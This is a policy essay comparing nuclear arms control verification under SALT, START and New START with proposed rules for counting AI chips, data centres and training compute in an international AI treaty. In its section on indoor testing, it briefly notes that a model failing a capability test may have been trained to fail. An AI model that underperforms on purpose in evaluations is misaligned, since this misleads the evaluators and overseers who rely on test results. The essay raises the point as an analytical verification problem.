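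Suppose a state has 400 silos, each holding a missile built to carry three warheads. If a treaty attributes three warheads to each missile, the total is 1,200, which the other side can calculate from satellite photographs. Inspections are needed only to check that no missile carries more than three. If the treaty instead counts actual loads and the state declares one warhead on each missile, the total is 400. This is much closer to the truth, but without inspections the other side knows only that the number is probably between 400 and 1,200.

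### How access ended

Both governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. They still extended the treaty in February 2021 for five years, the longest it allowed. In November 2022, nine months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia postponed a meeting on resuming inspections.

On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START but said Russia would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Five weeks later Russia also stopped sending data on its nuclear forces, according to *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023). Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, at first said the halt included notices of missile tests. The next day he said Russia would continue to announce launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

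From then on, the United States had to judge Russian compliance without inspections or current declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official American finding that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. *After New START* (2026) says instead that American officials reported Russia below the limits until the treaty expired. Russia's last declared total was one warhead below the limit, so a single submarine returning from repairs could have put it over. With inspections and regular data, the two sides could probably have settled the question.

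### The charge that New START was weakly verifiable

In *The INF Treaty and New START*, published by the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, Schneider (2026) argues against New START. He argues that Russia could have added warheads to its missiles during the years without inspections, so its deployed total might be much higher than Western estimates. He also reports that in 2026 the State Department said Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's central limits more than once.

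Even before access ended, other critics objected that New START allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, and dropped START I's permanent monitoring of the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the treaty significantly improved American knowledge, because identifiers let inspectors account for every missile and bomber and inspectors checked real warhead numbers for the first time. This is a good answer for 2011 to 2020, when inspectors could visit bases, but identifiers are of little use without those visits.

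Schneider is right that Russia could have added warheads unseen, but he presents this only as a possibility. A very large secret increase would have been difficult. If about 70 of Russia's 540 deployed missiles and bombers in 2022 were bombers, it had about 470 missiles. Adding 1,000 warheads would have meant an average of about two more per missile, even though some types were built to carry only one. Kristensen found in 2011 that Russia normally loaded its missiles to capacity, which left little room for more. But Russia has since replaced many of those missiles, and Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, believes it could now add warheads much faster than the United States. Russia Matters quotes her warning that Russia could "sprint away from us".

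The treaty's defenders can also make the older argument that verification needs to detect only cheating large enough to matter. In a report to Congress on Russian forces, the Pentagon judged that even a surprise attack with a secretly expanded Russian arsenal would have "little to no effect" on the American ability to retaliate. The main reason was that extra Russian warheads would not make American submarines at sea easier to find. This judgment is relevant to the fear of a disarming attack, but not to the complaint that the United States was keeping to limits that Russia may have broken.

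### The position in late 2026

The day before New START expired on 5 February 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said neither side was bound any longer, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. The ministry added that Russia intended to act responsibly and take American policy into account. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

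The United States has not promised to keep to the old limits, though Schneider wrote in June that it still appeared to be doing so. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants a new agreement that includes China. RFE/RL reports that he also insists that arms control not ignore violations and that the United States negotiate from strength.

Russia blames Washington for the lack of limits. In July Ryabkov said that the United States had chosen an arms race by refusing to observe limits voluntarily, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. In September the Kremlin said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

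On 19 November Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals. But Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks, which may leave a little more room for negotiation. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported in December that no negotiations were under way.

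Ryabkov said in June that older agreements on missile launches and large exercises remained in place and that the hotlines still worked, according to Kunitsyna (2026) of the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, and sensors can still record missile tests. But the commitment not to interfere with this equipment lapsed with the treaty, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* points out, and so did the commission where the two sides could discuss suspected violations.

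Both the United States and Russia could add warheads to their existing missiles, and neither can now check whether the other is doing so. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* notes that each American Minuteman III now carries one warhead but was designed for three.

An informal promise to keep to the old limits would not solve this problem. In Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, calls such a promise largely symbolic without inspections, though he thinks it could make the next few years slightly more predictable.

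The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes a more ambitious alternative that builds on SALT II. Each side would help the other check its forces by satellite, without letting inspectors onto its bases. In principle, a crew could open a silo at an agreed time so that satellite images would show whether it held a missile. The images would not show how many RVs were under the nose cover, so a treaty that relied on this method would have to limit only launchers or go back to attributing warheads to them.

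## Applying the counting rules to AI chips, data centres and training runs

Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to choose between counting what outsiders can see and gaining access to the rest. Governments worry about what an AI model might be able to do, such as run cyberattacks or help someone develop a biological weapon. A model acquires such abilities in training, when computers adjust its internal values through an enormous number of calculations. Before training, nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do.

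In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but chose to limit computing because it is "an available proxy".

### What AI proposals count

Computing hardware comes in layers, as missiles do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips mounted on circuit boards with memory, boards enclosed in servers, servers connected into clusters, and clusters housed in data centres. A satellite photographs only the building and the equipment around it. Proposals differ in which layer they count:

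| Object of the count | What it stands for | Who can count it | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Places where a developer could train a large model | Satellite analysts | Which chips are inside and what they are doing |
| Electric power | The number of chips a site can run | Satellite analysts, from cooling equipment | How much computing the chips do for each watt |
| Chips | The computing speed available | Manufacturers and inspectors | How long the chips run, and on what |
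| Training compute | The capability of the finished model | The developer, or inspectors on site | Better training methods |

Chips and training compute have similar units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so the size of a training run is a number of FLOP. The speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second. The two are related by:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time.

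An inspector who counts the chips and identifies their model knows the first two terms, but the other two depend on how the owner runs the site.

Negotiators could set a limit in either unit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes a "compute threshold" as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to verify all computing above that threshold. An agreement would also have to name the chip types it covers. The survey covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary processors or gaming graphics cards could also be used to violate an agreement.

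### Baker's lessons from nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three groups of agreements: American and Soviet arms limits, bans on nuclear tests, and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure.

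Weaker verification systems have failed, as when the IAEA's earlier inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to some of them. The American and Soviet treaties have a good record, but as Baker notes, neither side is widely believed to have attempted a secret build-up far beyond the limits, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught one.

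Baker concluded that, with two preparations, the main problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those governments had managed with nuclear weapons. Engineers would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data and software, and governments would need to start with a limited system that they could easily extend. Nuclear verification grew this way, starting with satellites alone in 1972 and adding inspections of medium-range missiles in the late 1980s and then of long-range ones.

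Baker also sketched a system for tracking AI chips, using methods with nuclear precedents. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and governments would report where every chip was. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Monitors outside chip factories would check what left, as American monitors did at the Russian missile factory in Votkinsk.

Random checks work well on large stocks. If cheating requires *M* chips out of a total of *N*, the number of checks that gives a probability *p* of finding at least one of them is:

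checks = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *M*/*N*).

Suppose a country has declared 1.5 million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them. About 350 random checks would give a 90 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. Baker assumed a world stock of 2.5 billion chips, to avoid underestimating the work, and estimated that 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year would be needed. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, taking chips out of service for inspection would cost 0.006 per cent of world output, compared with 0.002 per cent for nuclear inspections.

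These figures are very rough, and they leave out the cost of building chips that inspectors can verify. Random checks also detect only declared chips that are missing or altered. They cannot find chips that nobody declared, which is why Baker put so much weight on watching the factories.

Baker's lessons are mostly about declarations, inspections and costs. They help with checking a count of chips, but a treaty would still need rules for how much each chip or site counts.

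### Later proposals for counting chips and training runs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), under the plan each side declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. The last rule resembles START I's ban on keeping nuclear cruise missiles at the wrong air base. Inspectors who found a training run at an unaudited site would have evidence of a violation without measuring the run.

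Gan points out a danger in pausing training while both countries keep buying chips. In his model, computing capacity doubles every six months. At the start of a pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret training to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips, so the leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond. With the costs and benefits Gan assumes, both countries would willingly keep to the agreement only until month 18.9.

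That date depends on invented inputs and is not a forecast. But the mechanism is plausible and resembles the problem of spare missiles under SALT. A limit on use does not restrict the capacity a country holds in reserve for a breakout.

Scher and colleagues would limit both training runs and chips:

- Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
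- Developers may not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any group of chips faster than 16 Nvidia H100s has to be in a declared, monitored facility.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have broken the first rule.

The chip limit backs up the limits on training. Sixteen H100s have a combined top speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. At a more realistic 40 per cent of top speed, they would take about 18 days and five years respectively. A developer could still break the ban with a small unmonitored cluster, but only very slowly, unless it combined several clusters.

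Many of the draft's administrative rules resemble START's. Governments would have 120 days to register their chip clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days, twice as often as New START required. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would still count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, just as an emptied silo still counted under START I.

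Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, is less hopeful about registers. She examined 24 of the IAEA's tools, including its material inventories. In a possible AI version of these, data-centre operators would list all their chips, servers and networking equipment. She rated its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists. This objection applies to an agreement modelled on the IAEA. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such body and gave their data to each other, which two AI powers could also do.

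Whether they would agree to it is a political question. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I came first with 58.7 and New START second with 56.8, though the exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose. They attribute the high scores to symmetry, since each superpower had as much reason and ability to demand inspections as the other. For AI, they expect lighter measures, such as reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events.

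### Estimating the chips at Horinger from outside

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much an outsider can learn without inspections. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity for the research group Epoch AI. They worked from the roof inwards:

1. They identified the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images. From these they calculated how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts.
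2. They allowed for empty racks. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, reports put occupancy in the area at about 76 per cent, which reduces 286 megawatts to about 217. The three buildings already in operation account for 170.
3. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
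4. They converted these into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of one H100. A 910C counts as 0.76.

The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The top of this range is almost four times the bottom. Most of the uncertainty is about what is inside the buildings, as it was with missiles. In 1969 American agencies knew the number of Soviet ICBM launchers to within about one per cent, and observers can count data-centre buildings almost as easily. Epoch AI followed the Horinger site from the first land clearing in October 2023 to the opening of the first building in June 2025. A building there takes about two years to go from an empty shell to full operation, so observers have plenty of warning of a new one.

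Cooling equipment is a good place to start because the huge chillers that a large site needs are hard to hide, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes. According to the same article, images, permits and hardware specifications together can give capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". This may be true of American sites with detailed public records, but the Horinger interval is not narrow. TechSpot reports that estimates from Epoch AI's cooling model can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed.

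Satellite images also gave clues about which buildings were in use. Water vapour hung over a cooling tower, and moving fans left coloured "ghosts" in the pictures. Neither clue could show whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions with an existing one (inference).

A wide interval can still be good enough to show that one site is much larger than another. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity. Even if Horinger's true capacity were 141,000 H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 would be about eight times as large. But if a treaty limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, nobody could tell from these images whether Horinger complied.

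A count of buildings would be even less informative. Cottier and Bye put Nvidia's B200 chip at about 2.5 H100-equivalents. If Huawei could replace its 105,000 Ascend 910Cs with B200s, computing capacity would rise from about 80,000 to 262,000 H100-equivalents in the same buildings, though they might need more cooling. Similarly, the United States put three-warhead Minuteman IIIs into silos that had held single-warhead missiles.

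### From treaty rules to AI rules

Some of the treaty rules already have close counterparts in proposals for AI. Others are extrapolations from the nuclear treaties:

| Treaty rule | AI version | Origin of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed number of warheads for each missile type | A fixed computing value for each chip model | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
| An empty silo still counts | A broken chip counts until officials certify its destruction | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
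| An aircraft with a functional, observable difference is exempt | A site is exempt if a visible or inspectable feature shows that it cannot train large models | Partly in the same draft, which exempts small or weakly connected groups of chips; the general rule is an extrapolation from SALT II |
| One MIRV test counts for the whole missile type | One frontier training run counts for all sites of the same design | Extrapolation from SALT II |
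| A new missile type counts for at least a set share of its capacity | A site counts for an agreed share of its top speed | Extrapolation from START I |

### One training run for a whole design

Under an AI type rule, a frontier training run would take the place of the flight test. If a developer had trained a frontier model at one site, every site of the same design would count towards the limit. The treaty would have to define a design, perhaps by its chips, networking and cooling.

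If Huawei had trained a frontier model in one of Horinger's buildings, the other buildings with the same servers and dense cooling would count too, and so might a similar building on Huawei's campus at Wuhu. Monitors could count the buildings in satellite photographs without having to find out which ones were used to train models, as American analysts counted the silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

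A type rule would be harder to apply to AI than to missiles. Radar can track a missile as it releases its warheads, but a training run produces no comparable event that outsiders can observe. The first sign may be the release of a finished model, and the developer may not say where it was trained. A type rule for AI would therefore need declarations or inspectors from the start, while the SALT II rule relied on evidence each side could collect for itself.

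Kissinger's panel assumed that an honest state would not test MIRVs on a missile it planned to deploy without them. This assumption does not hold for data centres, because an owner might train a model for three months and then use the same chips to serve customers for years. According to Huawei's documents, the servers at Horinger suit both jobs. If a company had ten identical sites and used only one for training, all ten would count as training sites.

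A treaty that counted only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would also let developers perfect their methods in runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, much as engineers could have perfected a MIRV bus on flights that released one warhead. A second, lower threshold for monitoring, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would reduce this problem.

The type rule would work best if training sites differed in design from sites that serve users. While the same design is used for both, the rule would soon cover nearly every large AI data centre, and it would be simpler to count them all by size.

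### A fixed value for each chip

Attributed numbers are the easiest treaty rule to transfer, because analysts already use them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed by the H100's. A chip gets this value whether or not it is in use, just as an SS-18 counted as ten warheads however many it carried.

The negotiators would have to agree on how to measure speed, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which gives the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger a total speed of 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Epoch AI lists the same site at 1.6 × 10²⁰, twice as much, because it measures speed with 8-bit numbers.

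A measure called total processing performance deals with this by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824.

Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on the H100 doubles the speed and halves the length, so the product stays the same. Another chip might gain more or less speed from shorter numbers, so the treaty would have to specify which figure applied.

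Speed is also only one measure of what a chip can do. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a group of chips counts as a cluster if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. START I similarly limited the throw-weight of a side's missiles, even if each missile was attributed few warheads.

Governments would probably bargain over the values, as they did over warhead numbers in START I. China might argue that the 910C performs worse in practice than its specifications, and ask for a value of 0.6 instead of 0.76. The 105,000 chips at Horinger would then count as 63,000 H100-equivalents instead of 79,800. Each side could test samples of the other's chips before agreeing, which would be far easier than testing the other's missiles.

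### Exempting sites that cannot train large models

Under SALT II, a tanker aircraft could be exempt if it had no bomb bay, which showed that it could not serve as a bomber. An AI agreement might similarly exempt a data centre with a feature that shows it cannot do the restricted work.

The network between chips is one candidate. Chips that train a large model together normally have to exchange results constantly, so slow connections delay the training. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together on a task, or if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. They chose this figure because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The limit would not cover two separate groups of 16 H100s joined by a slower link, as long as their owner did not use them together. It would cover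 three servers with eight H100s each in one building.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests excluding a data centre from further monitoring if it has too few chips, or chips of the wrong type, for a large training run. Inspectors would confirm this through visits and continuous monitoring. Engineers might one day design chips that run finished models well but train new ones very inefficiently. Such a chip would be a good counterpart to an aircraft without a bomb bay, but today's specialised inference chips are not limited enough. Progress in training one model across many small sites could also undermine exemptions based on size.

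Cooling comes closer to what SALT II required, because satellites can see it. Horinger's North zone contains buildings almost identical to those in the other two zones, but one of the North zone buildings had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof in August 2026, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye left the North zone out of their estimate because AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers and would overheat there. To fill those buildings with AI chips, Huawei would have to install more cooling where satellites could see it.

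A limit on networking would be much easier to reverse. Technicians could add cables indoors, out of satellites' view, so an exempt site would need seals, cameras or frequent visits. Negotiators could borrow a rule from START I, under which a country could not put nuclear cruise missiles back on a bomber after removing them. An exempt data centre could likewise lose its exemption permanently if inspectors found faster connections.

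An owner's promise to use a site only for inference should not be enough. Monitors could not learn what the site can do from that promise, just as they could not learn what a tanker aircraft can do from a white stripe painted on it.

### How much a site of 100,000 chips would count for

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100. The developer trains one model for 90 days and uses 40 per cent of the chips' top speed. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the run takes:

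100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A treaty that attributed to each site the most it could do in a year would give a much larger number:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This is ten times the size of the actual run. Counting the Minuteman III at its tested maximum of seven warheads would have given only 2.3 times its real load of three.

The tenfold gap has two causes. The chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, which accounts for a factor of 2.5, and they trained for 90 days instead of 365, which accounts for a factor of four. Negotiators could remove the first by agreeing that every site counts at 40 per cent of its top speed:

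| Rule | Annual count (FLOP) | Count compared with the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| Count the training that took place | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Attribute 40 per cent of top speed all year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4 |
| Attribute full speed all year | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 10 |

START I also used a figure of 40 per cent, for the share of a new missile's throw-weight that set its minimum number of warheads. The match is a coincidence, but both figures would serve a similar purpose, which is to allow for the fact that no machine uses all its capacity for the job the treaty limits.

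The comparison with the Minuteman III also depends on how busy the site is. If the developer trained four such models one after another, the site would do 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training in a year, and counting it at full capacity would overstate this by a factor of only 2.5, close to the figure for the Minuteman III.

As with missiles, a high attributed number would encourage owners to use the capacity already counted against their limit. If a developer's site counted for 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP however much training it did, training less would not free up any room under the limit. By training all year instead of for 90 days, the developer could do about four times as much training without changing its count.

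If both countries used their chips in the same way, they could correct for the overcount by setting a higher limit. But a higher limit would be unfair if one country used most of its chips to serve customers and the other used most of them for training, because equal counts would mean very different amounts of training. The first country would probably ask for a discount on inference sites, like the one START I gave bombers, and would then have to show which sites those were.

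Counting the training that actually took place would avoid the problem, but it would need records or inspectors inside the data centre. New START made the same trade-off when it began counting the warheads actually on each missile instead of attributing a fixed number. A capacity count also cannot enforce a limit on single runs, because the compute a run uses depends on how long it lasts. At 40 per cent of top speed, this site would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, 10²⁵ in three days and 10²⁶ in 29 days.

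### Compute thresholds in European and American law

Some laws already use training compute as a proxy for risk. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents.

Under Article 52 the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence, such as its number of users, suggests that it is powerful enough.

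The European system treats models much as SALT II treated MIRVs and bombers. A model counts unless its developer can show that it should not, so the burden of proof falls on the party with the most information. But SALT II required a feature that the other side could observe, while a developer can rely on a written argument about its model. Gromyko made a similar argument when he said that most launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk had no MIRVs. One advantage of the European system is that the European Commission can decide a disputed case without the developer's agreement, a power that the American and Soviet commission lacked.

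California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Their strictest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into an original and an upgrade.

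The 90-day run at the 100,000-chip site would exceed both the European and American thresholds. A 20-day run there would use about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds only the European threshold.

Revenue is an odd addition from an arms control perspective, because two companies could train identical models and only the one with higher revenue would have to publish a plan. Revenue doesn't measure what a model can do, so it is presumably a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance. It does have one practical advantage over compute, because companies already keep accounts that auditors and tax authorities can check.

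The compute figures rest mainly on self-reporting. The developer calculates them from how long its chips ran and how heavily they were used. SALT II and START also relied on declarations, but each side could check them against its own satellite photographs. Outside evidence about training runs is much weaker. On Epoch AI's central estimate, all the chips operating at Horinger could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days at 40 per cent of top speed (21 to 81 days across the confidence interval). An outsider could therefore challenge a claim that exceeded the site's capacity, but could not show that a developer had crossed the threshold without declaring it.

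The laws also create different incentives from a treaty limit. START I capped each side's total, so every extra warhead used up part of the allowance. The European and American laws set no cap, and a developer takes on the same duties at 1.1 times the threshold as at 50 times. It therefore has a reason to stop just below the threshold but little reason to hold back once above it.

Legislators and regulators can change these thresholds more easily than two rival governments could. The European Commission can amend its threshold through secondary legislation, whereas under START I both governments normally had to agree to change an attributed warhead number. Scher and colleagues tried to combine speed with consent in their draft treaty. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United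 States and China approved it.

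## Where AI differs from missiles, and what could compensate

### Less compute for the same capability

A missile's throw-weight limits how many warheads it can carry, and SALT II restricted the use of lighter reentry vehicles, which would have let a missile carry more. Training compute limits a model's capability much more loosely. Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so each year they need less compute to reach a given capability. A fixed FLOP limit therefore permits increasingly capable models.

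Estimates of how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models' estimated capabilities with their training compute and release dates, has a central estimate of sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older range of twofold to sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest figure.

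If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a training run at a fixed limit *L* can after *t* years match a model that would have needed *L* × *r*ᵗ when the limit was set. Take the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and a sixfold fall each year. After two years a lawful run could match a model that once needed:

10²⁴ × 6² = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024 took three times as much compute as the draft's limit. At this rate, a developer could match the model two years later with about 8 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth of the limit.

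| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the estimate | Time until a fixed limit is ten times too loose |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 25 months |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 12 months |
| 60× | MIRI | 7 months |

The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years. If the compute needed to reach a given AI capability fell sixfold each year, a compute threshold proposed on the first day of talks that long would be 88 times too high by the signing.

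None of these rates is reliable. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and Epoch AI warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. The drift might also slow under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The benefit grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the past progress came from scaling up, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would slow later progress. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the runs a treaty would cover. Developers could also still improve their training data.

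The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule, for example by a factor of six each year unless both governments agree on another figure. The schedule would need regular correction. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the threshold would be almost five times too high after three years. If it fell only threefold a year, the threshold would be eight times too low by then and would ban runs the treaty was never meant to stop. Inspection procedures would need updating too. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) notes that the chemical weapons treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

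A lower threshold also does nothing about unmonitored developers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that training dangerous models could eventually take so little compute that small, unmonitored clusters would be enough. The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but after two years of sixfold annual improvement they could produce an equally capable model in 51 days.

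Barnett therefore thinks that a pause of more than a few months would probably also need restrictions on research, much as SALT II restricted lighter reentry vehicles. The research restrictions would be far harder to check, because radar could help analysts estimate what a missile released but can't detect an idea such as a new algorithm. The suggested way to verify them is to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly.

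This drift affects fixed limits on FLOP most. Values attributed to chips remain accurate, because a better algorithm does not change a chip's top speed.

### Training and testing indoors

The Soviet Union could not develop a reliable MIRV without test flights that American radars could track, whereas AI developers train and test their models inside their own buildings.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument exists for AI models. Researchers are studying what the parts of a neural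 network do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

AI tests also give less definite results. A missile that releases ten reentry vehicles can carry at least ten, and its throw-weight limits how many more it could hold. A model that passes a hacking test can do at least that much, but a model that fails may have had poor instructions or too little time, or its developer may have trained it to fail. START I dealt with artificially low test results by setting a minimum based on throw-weight. A minimum based on training compute would be much less reliable, because the relation between compute and capability keeps changing.

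Governments could agree on a set of tests and station evaluators inside laboratories to run them. Barnett suggests outside audits, interviews with staff, and resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who work permanently at power plants. Seven of the eight AI proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-site inspectors. The idea also has a precedent, since about thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

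The inspectors at Votkinsk had an easier job than AI evaluators would, because they checked the missiles leaving the factory without having to judge the missiles' quality. AI evaluators would need to understand the models, and people with those skills are expensive. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

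Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023, using the same evaluations for models from different companies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the results to compare these models. But a company has more reason to cooperate with a friendly government than with a rival one, and an evaluator sees only the models that the company presents.

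Inspectors could also ask a developer for the records of a declared training run, repeat some of the calculations, and check that the results match. This would expose a false declaration but not an undeclared run.

This difference weakens the SALT II type rule most, because the rule depended on a test that the other side could observe for itself. Attributed values for chips do not have this problem, because each side can obtain a chip and measure its speed.

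### Data centres have customers

A missile silo has one purpose, and the United States had stopped adding launchers five years before SALT I froze their number. The AI industry is still growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the computing power of the world's stock of AI chips grows at the same pace, it would reach a ceiling of twice today's level in about nine months.

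Overcounting therefore sacrifices much more than it did for missiles. When the Soviet Union agreed to count all 180 launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, it gave up at least 91 places under the treaty's limit that it was not using. Suppose a country has a million AI chips in data centres of one design, and uses 200,000 to train models and 800,000 to serve hospitals, banks and software companies. A limit of 500,000 training chips would not affect it if inspectors could tell the two groups apart. But if the rule counted every chip in data centres of that design as a training chip, the country would have to switch off 500,000 chips that could have been serving customers.

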